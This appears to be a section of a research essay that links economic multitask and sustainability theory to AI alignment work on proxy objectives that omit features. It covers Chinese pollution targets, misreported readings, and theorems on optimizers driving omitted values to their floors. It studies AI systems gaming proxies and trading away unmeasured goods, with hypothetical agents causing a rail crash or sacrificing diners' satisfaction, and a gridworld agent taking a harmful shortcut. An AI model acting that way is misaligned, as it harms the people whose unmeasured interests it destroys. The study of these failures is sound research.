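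This is close to the worry about subset proxies in AI, and economists call it a multitask problem, after a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. But weak incentives to reduce lead don't mean that lead must rise. A study by He and colleagues found that firms just upstream of a station also released less ammonia nitrogen per unit of output, although the national targets mostly left it out at the time. Nearly half the firms didn't report this pollutant, so the estimate is rough. Still, it makes sense that treating wastewater to remove one pollutant will often remove some of another. Effort aimed at a measured good can also benefit an unmeasured one if the same action helps both.

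### Officials with a growth target

None of the evidence so far involves GDP as a target. Chinese local officials have come closer than almost anyone to having GDP as their objective, because their superiors set them growth targets and compared their results. *Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off* examines growth targets and fine-particle pollution across Chinese cities from 2001 to 2010, and reports a trade-off between growth and clean air that eased once environmental performance became part of officials' evaluations. This evidence is only suggestive, because cities with ambitious growth targets may differ from others in many ways.

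A change in the rules gives a better test. In late 2005, the central government made cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions a main criterion for judging mayors and city party secretaries. *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) studied the effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places strongly affected by a policy with changes elsewhere. The new criterion reduced both sulphur dioxide emissions and GDP growth. Officials had apparently been achieving some of their growth by allowing more pollution, and gave up part of that growth when their superiors started judging them on pollution too.

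China's control of sulphur dioxide is about the best evidence available for anyone who blames the missing measure. *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* points out that China set the same target for cutting emissions in two successive five-year plans. Emissions rose by 28% under the first plan and fell by 14% under the second, which tied officials' promotion to the target. The difference didn't come from a new statistic or from anyone acquiring ownership of the air. The second plan also brought in other policies, so the fall shouldn't be credited to promotion alone.

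### Changing the number instead of the air

An official who needs a better reading can also report a false one. Stoerk (2018), in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China*, checked official sulphur dioxide figures against NASA satellite data and concluded that compliance was "initially rhetorical but later real". The policy eventually cut pollution by 11%. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution* (2018), the satellite data showed a fall only from 2008, after the central government became able to monitor the gas itself. Studies that rely on official emissions figures from the policy's first years therefore need some caution.

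The scale of misreporting became clearer when China automated its air monitors, making the readings harder to tamper with. Cities switched over on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used 654 comparisons to look for a jump in the reported figures at each switch. Reported levels of PM10, a measure that includes coarser particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. Under-reporting was greater in cities with dirtier air, where officials would have had more to hide, which suggests that the jump did not come only from the new equipment.

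The false numbers probably did harm of their own. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had protected themselves too little because they believed the old readings.

### Why "GDP destroyed nature" claims too much

The officials in these studies had some control over pollution, and their superiors could reward or punish them based on the readings. Most people who deplete nature have no such stake in GDP. A trawler's owner, for example, neither gains nor loses when GDP changes. Free access to the fish is enough to explain what the owner does, and the monitoring studies give no reason to think GDP also plays a part.

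These findings don't refute the missing-price explanation either. A penalty attached to a reading works much like a price. In a county close to the limit, smoke on a monitored day risks stricter permits and lost highway money, while the same smoke on an unmonitored day carries no such risk. In effect, Zou found a price that applied one day in six, and He and colleagues found one that applied on one side of a monitoring station. Measurement matters because a regulator can't easily charge for something that nobody measures. But the hazardous-pollutant monitors in the United States and the river stations in China before 2003 show that people can measure something for years without changing how anyone treats it.

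GDP could still have contributed to the loss indirectly. Governments decide whether to limit fishing or tax a pollutant, and a government that judges itself by growth may be slower to do either. The evidence on Chinese growth targets fits this, although the effect is probably weaker in countries where officials' careers depend less directly on growth.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people held accountable for a measure will look after what it covers, or at least make the measure look good, while anything it omits depends on other protections.

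## What does an optimizer do with a feature its objective omits?

Economists have modeled how people work when their pay depends on a measure of only part of their job, and AI researchers later built a similar model for machines. In both models, effort or resources shift away from whatever the measure omits, provided that the omitted goods compete with the counted ones.

### Paying teachers for test scores

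The economic model came partly out of a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. As Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect what standardized exams don't test, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. (In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.)

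In the model, an employer hires someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures accurately, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a salary plus a bonus for each unit of basic skills taught. The best bonus is then

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is what one more unit of work on basic skills is worth to the school, B₂ is what one more unit of work on thinking is worth, and d is how much work on thinking each extra unit on basic skills displaces. Say B₁ is $10 and B₂ is $8. If the bonus displaces nothing, the school should pay the full $10. If each unit displaces half a unit of the other work, the bonus should be $6, and if it displaces a whole unit, $2. When d × B₂ reaches B₁, the school should pay nothing for test scores, even though the test is accurate and the skills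 are worth teaching. Noisy scores make the best bonus smaller still, because most people dislike pay that depends on luck.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a homeowner can measure whether a builder's work is on time, but not the builder's attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that an hour of work takes the builder the same effort whether it goes to speed or care, that a job done without any care is worthless, and that the builder will happily work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Any bonus for speed, however small, then makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops taking care and the job is worth nothing. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner wishes, so the best contract has no bonus.

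In another version of the model, which comes closer to depletion, the unmeasured task is looking after an asset, such as a machine, whose value is hard to assess from year to year. Workers paid by the piece will run the machine hard and skip maintenance, so the best contract for an employee is again a fixed wage. Strong incentives do less harm if the worker owns the machine, because the owner bears the loss when it wears out. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. The sole owner of a fishing lake is in much the same position as the franchisee, while crews on an open lake are more like piece-rate workers using someone else's machine.

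Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to AI. The designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward the give-and-take that keeps traffic moving. They suggest the reward for arriving quickly may have to be weaker than it could be, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperation has some effect.

The case for weak incentives only partly applies to AI. A fixed salary works for teachers because they will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. A system that learns only from its reward has no such tendency to do the unrewarded task, so weakening the reward may limit the damage without directing any effort to what the reward omits. Language models, which learn from human writing before they are trained on any reward, are probably somewhere between teachers and such a system.

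### Russell's observation

In an online comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

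Variables that an objective ignores tend to go to extremes rather than just drift, because the objective provides no stopping point. If lowering such a variable a little helps the counted goods, lowering it further usually helps them more, until it reaches a hard limit. In linear problems, where every trade-off has a constant rate, an optimizer can always find a best solution at a corner of the feasible region, where the variables have reached their limits.

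"Often" is accurate because some omitted variables don't affect the ones the objective counts. The optimizer gains nothing by raising or lowering those variables.

In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argued that combining a highly competent machine with an imperfectly specified objective is enough to assure catastrophe. His 2014 comment gives an intuition but no conditions under which it must hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model adds those conditions.

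### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes that people value. Their model has these parts:

- **State:** a list of numbers, one for each attribute. More of an attribute is always better.
- **Feasibility constraint:** a rule C(s) ≤ 0 that decides which states are possible. C rises whenever any attribute rises, so more of anything uses up scarce resources.
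- **Floors:** the lowest value that each attribute can take.
- **True utility:** a function U(s) that rises with every attribute.
- **Proxy utility:** a function that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, which are the omitted features.

The optimizer moves through feasible states until the proxy is as close as it can get to its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimizer as a black box and assume nothing else about its route.

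The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention and the page has limited space, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement is harder but possible, so the designers include those two in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being. Each attribute has a minimum of zero.

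Suppose the feed starts in random order at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares already add up to the limit of 100, so raising one attribute requires lowering another. The table follows an optimizer that raises the two counted attributes together and cuts the two omitted ones together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
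|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout the table, while true value peaks at 20 and ends below where it started. The last step is especially wasteful because it raises the proxy by 1% and lowers true value by almost two points. Designers who watched only the proxy would miss the decline in true value.

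Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and true value eventually fell below its starting level each time. The final true value also depends on how many attributes are optimized. With the same constraint and floors, it is 10 for one attribute and 17.3 for three.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

By Theorem 1, whenever the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute, such as diversity, were still above its floor. Cutting diversity slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy ignores it, but would free some resources, because every attribute uses them. The optimizer could use those resources to increase revenue, which would raise the proxy. The state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy, so the optimizer had not finished.

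The feed example shows how this trade changes as diversity falls. Each row below cuts diversity by one point and uses everything this frees to raise revenue.

| Starting state | Resources freed | Change in revenue | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 13 | +2.74 | +1.74 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 9 | +0.83 | −0.17 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 1 | +0.07 | −0.93 |

The trade starts as a bargain and becomes a very bad deal, but it raises revenue in every row, and the proof of Theorem 1 uses only that fact. Because the proof doesn't involve true utility, the theorem can't establish that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be the best one available, as it would be if the omitted attributes were worth very little.

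### How far true value can fall

Theorem 2 is about true value. In the feed, the floors at zero limit the loss, and lowering them wouldn't change much, because the square of a negative number is positive and so uses up resources too. Neth uses a constraint without this quirk. There are two attributes, x and y, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The outcome of full optimization depends on the floor for y:

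| Floor for y | Final x | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −20 | 4.32 | −15.68 |

Lowering the floor on y from 0 to −20 lets the optimizer gain 0.07 of x by reducing y by another 20. With a low enough floor, true value can become arbitrarily low.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this always happens. For every level of true value, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least that much must be compact. Then, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any level of true value, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimization drives true value down to that level or below. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some level, an optimizer can push some proxy to its limit while true value keeps returning to at least that level.

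A set of this kind is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch off to infinity. In the example, the states worth at least zero all fit inside a box. The constraint keeps x and y below about 4.32, and since their sum is at least zero, neither can be below about −4.32.

The proof that compactness leads to large losses reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Among the feasible states worth at least zero, one has the highest proxy, and compactness guarantees that such a state exists. Starting from there, cut an omitted attribute and spend what this frees on a counted one. The proxy is now higher than in any state worth at least zero, so an optimizer that pushes the proxy all the way must end up with true value below zero. The floor only has to be low enough to leave room for the cut. (Neth objects, among other things, that real floors may not be so low.)

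Diminishing returns usually make the set compact. In the example, raising x from 3 to 4 uses 8 units of resources, and raising it from 4 to 5 would use 16. Cutting y from 0 to −1 frees half a unit, and cutting it from −1 to −2 frees only a quarter. Each cut still lowers true value by one point, but the resources it frees raise x by less and less, so the losses eventually outweigh the gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the true value gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. Sensitivity can fall as an attribute grows, either because people value further increases less or because each increase takes more resources. The set is compact if sensitivity falls towards zero for every attribute, true utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the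 constraint meets one further technical condition.

Without diminishing returns, omission can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Gaining a unit of y always requires giving up one unit of x, which is worth half as much. The optimizer reduces x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 implies, and true value rises throughout.

### Scarcity, competition and the limit

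Both theorems assume that resources eventually run out. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 3, 3), where the squares add up to only 20. The optimizer can raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each without touching diversity or well-being, which takes true value from 8 to 18.8. After that, further gains have to come from the omitted attributes. But the proxy doesn't reward this harmless route over others. An optimizer that cut diversity early, for no benefit, would reach the same final score.

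They also assume that every good competes with every other, but the competition can be very slight. For example, suppose two goods, a and c, are constrained by a² + 0.01c² ≤ 100, and the objective omits c, which starts at 10. Keeping c there uses only 1% of the resources, and cutting it to zero raises the maximum value of a from about 9.95 to 10. A full optimizer still makes that cut, though a designer might reasonably have judged the two goods unrelated.

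Some omitted goods don't compete with measured ones. For example, cleaning up the air on days when American regulators took readings apparently didn't make it dirtier on days when they took none.

The theorems describe where optimization ends up, but not how long it takes or what happens if it stops early. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents the strength of optimization as a number, k. In one version, an agent that starts with no preference among states reaches each state with probability proportional to e^(k × v), where v is the value the agent assigns it. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. By this formula, the expected value to people is 0.5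 when k is 0, 0.49 when k is 1, and 0.26 when k is 10. When k is 100, it is practically zero because the agent almost always causes the crash.

The objective of the agent at the junction covers all four settings but gets one of them wrong. Cross and colleagues also find conditions under which an objective can be catastrophic even if it depends on every attribute people care about, so adding the missing features doesn't guarantee safety. However, they show only that such objectives exist, whereas Theorem 2 applies to every proxy that omits something.

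Stopping early can give much better results than optimizing to the limit. In the feed, an optimizer that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would maximize true value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, without assuming a list of attributes or shared resources. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes brings about a catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. In their example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to satisfy it.

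This resembles the economists' case for weak incentives, with a weaker optimizer in place of a smaller bonus. The right amount of optimization is hard to know. In the feed, the proxy keeps rising smoothly past 10, so the score doesn't show that true value has peaked.

### When counted and omitted goods rise together

Many goods support each other instead of competing. Suppose the example stays the same except that people engage well only with a varied feed, so the quality of engagement can never exceed the diversity of the content. The optimizer can no longer reach (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because engagement would fall to zero along with diversity. It ends up near (8.2, 4.1, 4.1, 0), with a true value of 16.3, slightly above the starting value of 16.

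The proxy still omits diversity, but the proof of Theorem 1 no longer applies to diversity. Once diversity has fallen to the level of engagement, cutting it further also lowers engagement, and the resources this frees can't make up for the loss. But diversity does fall from 7 to 4.1, because the optimizer keeps only as much as engagement requires. Well-being, which supports neither of the counted attributes, still falls to zero. Similarly, a farmer who cared only about the harvest would have reason to keep only enough bees to pollinate the crops.

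Sometimes one action improves both goods, as when treating wastewater for one pollutant also removes another. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, this makes d negative. If each extra unit of work on basic skills also adds half a unit of work on thinking, the best bonus for test scores rises from $10 to $14. So a school should pay more or less than the measured skill is worth depending on how the two kinds of teaching interact, which it may not know.

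Past correlation between two goods is less reassuring than this kind of dependence, because they may have risen together only because nobody was optimizing hard for one of them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how the correlation between a proxy and the true goal changes among outcomes with increasingly high proxy scores. As extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation fades to zero, and optimizing the proxy becomes useless. With still more extreme errors, the correlation turns negative, and further optimization does harm. Neth suggests that Theorem 1 helps explain why such correlations break down, since an optimizer that can raise the counted good by cutting the omitted one will do so, however closely the two moved together before.

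## When does losing an omitted good make things worse overall?

When an optimizer uses up a good that its objective omits, people may still be better off overall, because their gains in other goods can outweigh the loss. Much of today's farmland used to be forest, and few people would want all of that forest back. Since the 1970s, economists have debated when produced goods can make up for lost nature. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people want, have asked when raising a proxy lowers true value. In both fields, the answer depends heavily on substitutability, or how well more of one good makes up for less of another.

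### Keep the total or keep each part?

Weak sustainability is the view that a generation may run down nature as long as total wealth per person doesn't fall. The economist Robert Solow argued for it in *Sustainability*. He argued that goods can replace one another, so someone who can't eat one species of fish can eat another, and "we do not owe to the future any particular thing". His *Almost practical step toward sustainability* describes the obligation as preserving productive capacity, so a society using up its oil has to replace it with something else.

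The record of past warnings supports this view. As the World Bank points out, William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 about running out of coal, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) projected mineral shortages that have yet to appear. People found substitutes and became more productive.

Strong sustainability requires each generation to maintain natural capital separately from produced capital. Its supporters think the two are complements, so each is of little use without the other. Herman Daly uses fishing as an example in *Discussion of Wilfred Beckerman's article 'Sustainable Development'* (Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski, 1995), a reply to an economist's criticism of the whole idea of sustainable development. The world's catch was once limited by the number of boats but is now limited by the number of fish, and a fleet is worthless to whoever inherits it if there are no fish left.

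Daly rejected "absurdly strong sustainability", his term for banning mining or preventing every extinction. He would let a country use up its oil as fast as it develops renewable substitutes, but it would have to invest the oil money in new energy supplies or energy efficiency. A believer in weak sustainability would be just as satisfied if the country invested the money in law schools that earned the same return.

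Daly argued that if produced capital were a near-perfect substitute for nature, people would have had no reason to make it, since nature had already supplied the equivalent. This rules out near-perfect substitution but still allows a good deal of imperfect substitution. He also argued that nobody can build the same wooden house with half the timber, however many saws and carpenters they add. That is hard to dispute, but people can build with brick instead, which Daly counted as swapping one natural resource for another. Beckerman (1995), in *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability,' Sir?*, replied that the complementarity argument confused different concepts. Daly himself allowed some substitution at the margin, as when someone turns a right-hand glove inside out to wear on the left hand, so the disagreement is about how far substitution can go.

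### Hartwick's rule

In 1977, John Hartwick worked out how a country could live indefinitely off a resource that runs out. It should invest everything it earns from extraction, after costs, in produced capital. In a country whose only assets are machines and oil, this means keeping

price of machines × change in machines + price of oil × change in oil = 0

Under certain assumptions, consumption then stays constant forever even though the oil supply keeps shrinking. In the earlier example of the felled forest, the rule would require the country to invest all of the $60 million that the standing trees were worth.

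*The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2000) assumes that population and technology stay constant and that competitive markets put a price on every kind of capital. A country can follow the rule for a while and still consume more than it could sustain, because today's prices depend on the economy's current path, even if that path is unsustainable. This contradicts one of two common beliefs about the rule that the paper rejects, that a country following it must be living within its means.

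Contrary to the other belief, Hartwick's rule can work even if produced capital can't replace nature. Asheim and Buchholz show that it applies in a model where produced capital is used only to extract a natural resource. A society that lives off a forest this way may do more for future generations by letting trees grow than by accumulating saws. The rule is therefore less tied to weak sustainability than many people believe, provided that the prices are right. The prices are wrong in the forest example because the $60 million covers only the timber, so the rule requires no investment to make up for the water that the forest used to clean.

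Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva (2005), in *Capital Accumulation and Resource Depletion*, estimated how much produced capital 70 countries would have had in 2000 if they had followed Hartwick's rule. They added each country's income from oil, gas, coal and minerals in every year after 1970 to the produced capital it had in 1970. Nigeria would have had about 4.6 times as much produced capital in 2000 as it actually did, and Venezuela about 3.7 times as much. No country that got more than 15% of its GDP from these resources had followed the rule.

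Indonesia did better, investing more than it earned from these resources. By the standard of weak sustainability, its use of oil therefore need not have been a net loss, even though subtracting depletion sharply cut its growth rate in Repetto and colleagues' accounts. Hamilton and colleagues didn't count the timber and soil that Repetto's team deducted. The comparison is somewhat biased against countries that exported a lot of resources, because the data overstate the income they should have invested and the method doesn't count spending on education, but it is hard to explain a gap as large as Nigeria's by these biases.

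### How much can produced goods make up for?

Economists measure substitutability with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two goods they use when the relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is high, a small price rise makes people switch. Economists usually call two goods substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

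Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, use the standard formula for welfare with two goods:

welfare = (a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here C is the amount of produced goods, E is the amount nature provides, a is the weight on produced goods, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. If the goods are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and welfare is a weighted average of the two amounts. As σ approaches zero, welfare approaches whichever amount is smaller, so extra boats add nothing to welfare without extra fish.

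To see how much the elasticity matters, suppose produced capital and nature both start at 1 and have equal weight. In each period, produced capital grows by 47% and nature shrinks by 20%, roughly the per-person changes in produced and renewable natural capital between 1995 and 2020. The equal weights are arbitrary, so this is an illustration, not an estimate.

| Periods passed | Produced capital | Nature | Welfare, perfect substitutes | Welfare, elasticity 1 | Welfare, elasticity 0.5 | Welfare, no substitution |
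|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.64 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.51 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 0.41 | 2.54 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Welfare keeps rising if the two goods are perfect substitutes and falls from the start if they can't be substituted at all. The most troublesome case is an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, where welfare is the harmonic mean of the amounts of the two goods, 2/(1/C + 1/E). Welfare rises at first, so anyone who checked after one period would conclude that the trade was good. By the second period, welfare is just below its starting level, and it keeps falling.

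At this elasticity, welfare can never exceed twice the amount of nature, however much produced capital people build. After four periods, nature is down to 0.41, which caps welfare at 0.82.

Equal weights exaggerate nature's importance relative to its market value. If produced capital and renewable nature are weighted in proportion to their shares of world wealth (32% and 6%) and the elasticity is 0.5, welfare rises to 1.77 after four periods and drops below 1 only in the ninth. At 25 years per period, the smaller weight on nature delays the loss by about 175 years but doesn't prevent it.

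An elasticity of 1 is also the dividing line for a resource that can't regrow, such as oil. Hamilton (1995) argues in *Sustainable development, the Hartwick rule and optimal growth* that consumption eventually declines if the elasticity between the resource and produced capital is below 1, but can stay constant if it is exactly 1. Asheim and Buchholz call this analysis "interesting, but somewhat inaccurate". Citing Solow's work, they add that for consumption to stay constant at exactly 1, produced capital must contribute a larger share of output than the resource does.

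### What is the elasticity for nature?

The World Bank's main wealth estimates implicitly treat different assets as highly substitutable, but its 2024 report calls the weak sustainability framework "not appropriate today" because some natural assets, such as water and air, may be impossible to replace. The report also cites research finding that humanity has crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", limits on environmental change that scientists consider critical for sustaining life and economic activity. This research is a good reason to worry about particular resources, but it doesn't measure how substitutable they are.

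The Bank estimates the elasticity of substitution between nature and produced goods at 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.8, which makes them weak substitutes. The estimate comes from an early version of the study by Drupp and colleagues, who collected surveys that asked people how much they would pay for benefits from nature and checked how the answers varied with income. In the welfare formula, a 1% rise in income raises what people would pay for a given natural benefit by 1/σ percent, where σ is the elasticity, so the surveys give an indirect estimate of σ.

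In the November 2024 version, which uses 735 estimates from 396 studies, a 10% higher income goes with about 6% more willingness to pay. That implies an elasticity of 1.7, with an interval of 1.38 to 2.22. The revised estimate is therefore further from Daly's position. At that elasticity, welfare in the equal-weights example would keep rising, to 1.85 after four periods.

However, the estimate is much less informative about large losses than about small ones. When a survey included several sizes of change, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest, and their formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same no matter how scarce nature becomes. The World Bank expects substitution to get harder as resources approach critical levels. At an elasticity of 1.7 and equal weights, the formula implies that a world with no natural benefits would be as good as the present one if it had about 5.4 times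 as many produced goods. Nobody could live in such a world, so the elasticity must fall at some point as nature becomes scarcer.

The surveys also cover some benefits much better than others. Of the 735 estimates, 341 relate to the beauty of nature and only three to pollination. People can put a value on a view more easily than on pollination, because they may not know how much bees contribute to their food.

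Nature is also an input to production, and there the evidence is less favourable to weak sustainability. In *Is natural capital really substitutable?*, Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2019) found that most published estimates of substitutability don't withstand careful scrutiny. Their own evidence, from industrial energy use and farmland, suggests that substitutability may be low to moderate. The World Bank also reports research on 700,000 children in 46 countries, which found that where people cleared forest upstream, more young children downstream had diarrhoea, apparently because the water got dirtier. This shows that losing nature can reduce human capital too, although a treatment plant might have protected the children.

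Even if nature and produced goods are substitutes on average, nature becomes more valuable as it gets relatively scarce. Drupp and colleagues calculate the yearly change in its relative value as

(1/σ) × (growth of produced goods − growth of natural benefits)

Produced goods per person have grown by about 2% a year while natural benefits have shrunk by nearly 1%. With an elasticity of 1.7, the value of nature relative to produced goods should rise by about 1.7% a year. Accounts that hold this relative value fixed therefore undervalue future losses of nature.

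The World Bank tried a related correction by discounting future benefits from renewable nature at about 2% a year instead of 4%, with an adjustment for growth. This roughly doubled renewable nature's share of world wealth and reduced the growth in wealth per person between 1995 and 2020 from 21.4% to 17.7%, so the world as a whole would still pass the test of weak sustainability. But the correction only gives nature more weight in the total, so it can't show whether a particular part of nature is close to a level below which nothing can replace it.

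### When does full optimization leave people worse off?

Alignment theorists face a more abstract version of the same question, because a state with every omitted feature at its minimum could still be an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use compactness as their condition for large losses, but Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it guarantees a loss only if the features' minimum values are low enough. In Neth's example, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true value is x + y, an optimizer that raises only x ends with a true value of about 4.25 if neither feature can go below zero. True value falls from 6 if the optimizer started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 if it started at (2, 2), even though y drops to zero. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

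The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Suppose true value is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with x + y. The score ranks every state in the same order as before, and optimizing x still makes things worse from (3, 3). But every state now scores above zero, even those with y far below any realistic floor, so the set of states worth at least zero is unbounded and therefore not compact.

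Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present state.

Under Minimal Balance, full optimization of the proxy can't reach the best possible state. Under Actual Balance, it also leaves people worse off than when they started. In the example, true value is highest at about (3.32, 3.32), where y is well above zero, so Minimal Balance holds from any starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth more than any state with y at zero (at most 4.25), but fails at (2, 2).

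Neth also uses the model to work out when the omitted feature, y, is worth measuring. The best state has a value of 6.64 and the optimizer of x reaches 4.25, so measuring y and maximizing true value is better than optimizing the proxy if the measurement itself reduces value by less than about 2.4. From (2, 2), optimizing the proxy is still better than doing nothing.

Actual Balance is more useful than compactness for judging real cases, because it requires only a ranking of states and concerns the world as it is now. But accepting it means accepting that losing all of some good would be worse than the status quo, whatever people got in exchange, which is the hardest part of what the argument is supposed to prove. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the world is already somewhat balanced, and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. That seems plausible for clean air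 or fresh water, but less so for many of the smaller things an objective might omit.

### Objectives that mention everything

Neth's conditions would be irrelevant if the objective included every feature, but Cross and colleagues find that the result can still be catastrophic if the objective trades features off at the wrong rates. Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

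The frontier is the set of states in which raising one attribute requires lowering another. The general result is that when the possible states are bounded, an objective that counts every attribute can lead to any state on the frontier, depending on how it trades the attributes off. So if people would hate even one of those states, some objective that counts every attribute would lead to it.

To see how large the error has to be, suppose the objective in Neth's example now counts both x and y but gives x more weight, while people still value them equally.

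| Weight on x, with 1 on y | Final x | Final y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At a weight of 19, counting y makes no difference to the outcome. But doubling the weight on x loses less than 3% of the best possible value, so including a feature with a roughly correct weight is far better than leaving it out. These numbers depend on the shape of the constraint, and the loss from a wrong weight could be larger under other constraints.

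As at the railway junction, an objective can match human values in almost every state and still be catastrophic if it puts a narrow spike of high value on the worst one. Cross and colleagues call such objectives not particularly natural. To estimate how likely a catastrophic objective is, they would need a probability for each objective that training might produce. They suggest starting from evidence that machine learning tends to favour simple functions.

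### Substitutability and balance

The elasticity of substitution largely determines whether Actual Balance holds, though neither Neth nor the World Bank connects the two. In the standard welfare formula, if the elasticity is 1 or less, welfare falls to zero when nature does. Actual Balance then holds wherever people have some of both nature and produced goods, no matter how productive the economy could become. With an elasticity of 1.7 and equal weights on the two goods, it holds only if produced goods can never reach about 5.4 times their present level. The economists' dispute over large losses of nature is therefore also a dispute about whether Actual Balance holds for nature.

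The two fields also agree that including a good in the measure doesn't protect it if its weight is wrong. The World Bank's wealth total includes marine fish, but in that total, about $25 worth of new roads or buildings per person offsets the loss of nearly half the fish wealth per person.

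## Do real AI systems trade away what their objectives omit?

The theorems about omitted features describe an optimizer that pushes its proxy as high as possible. Real AI systems stop well short of that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that data, computing power and model size are finite, so a trained model almost never fully satisfies the objective its developers gave it. Language models also pick up habits from human writing that are not specified in any reward function. The theorems alone are therefore not enough to predict what these systems will do with a feature their objective omits.

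The evidence comes from experiments, developers' accounts of their own mistakes and a few accidents on the internet. In several of the best-known failures, the objective included the relevant feature but measured it badly.

### Toy worlds and learned rewards

Early experiments on side effects used very small worlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a game in which a box stood between an agent and its goal square. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. The reward covered only reaching the goal quickly, and the standard learning algorithms they tried took the short route. The failure came purely from what the reward omitted, although the designers had arranged the game so that keeping the box movable slowed the agent down.

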